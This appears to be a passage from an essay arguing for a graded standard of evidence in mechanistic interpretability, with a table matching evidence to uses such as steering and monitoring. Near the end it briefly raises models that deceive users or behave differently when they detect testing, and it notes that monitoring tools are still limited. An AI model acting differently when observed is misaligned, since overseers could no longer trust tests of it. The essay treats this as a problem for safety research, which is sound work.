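Not everyone accepts the change of direction. Neel Nanda, listed first on Google DeepMind's post, now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Gao replies that researchers have kept finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years would have served them badly. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes the dispute to the lack of an agreed end goal for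 the field. That seems right for the standard, since a complete explanation and a quick fix meet different needs.

### Idealisations

Philosophers of science have long noted that good explanations are often false in detail. The usual formula for a pendulum's period, T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is gravitational acceleration, assumes that the swings are tiny. It is wrong by about 0.8% for a swing of 20° to each side and by about 7% for a swing of 60°, so it would fail a tolerance of 0.1% in both cases. Physicists keep it because they know why it fails and how the error grows with the size of the swing.

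An explanation of a network could be an idealisation in the same sense, describing the legible structure and leaving out the messy heuristics. Google DeepMind's team is willing to either ignore those heuristics or "bound" them. A researcher who bounds them knows the most they can affect the result, and so how far to trust the explanation, as a physicist does with the pendulum, while one who ignores them knows only that the explanation worked on the inputs tested. The indirect-object circuit is closer to the second case, because nobody knew in advance that it would fail when a sentence repeats the right name.

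Idealising also requires deciding what to keep. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that neurons, attention heads and other obvious parts of a network often don't correspond neatly to functional roles. Researchers therefore need some theory of what the meaningful parts are before they can say which ones matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise treat explanations as theory-laden and value-laden, meaning that they depend on the concepts the researcher brings and on what the researcher cares about.

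Some explanations are still better than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes closely match the network's own states at each layer, so matching the output isn't enough. A researcher's interests may determine which behaviour to explain and how closely to match it, but whether the explanation matches depends on the network. Their definition also makes faithfulness a matter of degree, which suggests a way to keep the standard without rejecting every explanation that falls short of it.

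### Asking for more when more is at stake

Under a graded version of the standard, researchers treat the four conditions as an ideal and report how close an explanation comes to meeting each one. Gao already describes progress this way, as a move towards increasingly strong tests. He adds that this creates an incentive problem, because harder tests make results look less impressive.

A single overall grade would hide too much. The direction that steered Qwen into Chinese, for example, gave strong control at a depth where removing it did little, and an average of the two results would describe neither. Separate results for each condition would let readers judge whether the explanation is good enough for their purpose, since different uses need different evidence:

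| Use | Evidence that matters most | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a behaviour | Controllability, with checks for side effects | The edit changes something else |
| Monitoring for a behaviour | Natural mediation | The monitor relies on a correlation that breaks on new inputs |
| Ruling a behaviour out | A search for every route to it | The network uses a route outside the representation |
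| Describing the network's algorithm | All four conditions, with tests of rival explanations | The description fits the output but not the mechanism |

Researchers can then match their claims to their evidence. Someone who has only steered a model can say that a direction changes its output under the tested conditions, without calling the direction the model's representation of a concept. This greatly weakens the complaint that almost no explanation meets the standard, because a partial result can support a partial claim. But a paper that calls a partial result "the circuit" for a task still claims more than its evidence supports.

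The third row of the table shows that in one respect the standard isn't demanding enough. A representation could meet all four conditions on a task family while the network has another way to produce the same behaviour on inputs outside that family. Someone who wants assurance that a model will never deceive its users needs evidence about those inputs too.

Strong assurance also requires many tests, because rarer errors take more tests to find. If an explanation makes no wrong predictions in three thousand random tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in a thousand. The same confidence in a limit of one in a million takes about three million tests. Even then, a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.

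The systems whose mistakes would do the most harm are also the largest and hardest to explain, so requiring more evidence when more is at stake may mean requiring evidence nobody can yet provide. It would be better to rely less on the explanation and combine it with other safeguards than to lower the standard for those systems. For example, Anthropic's monitoring includes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
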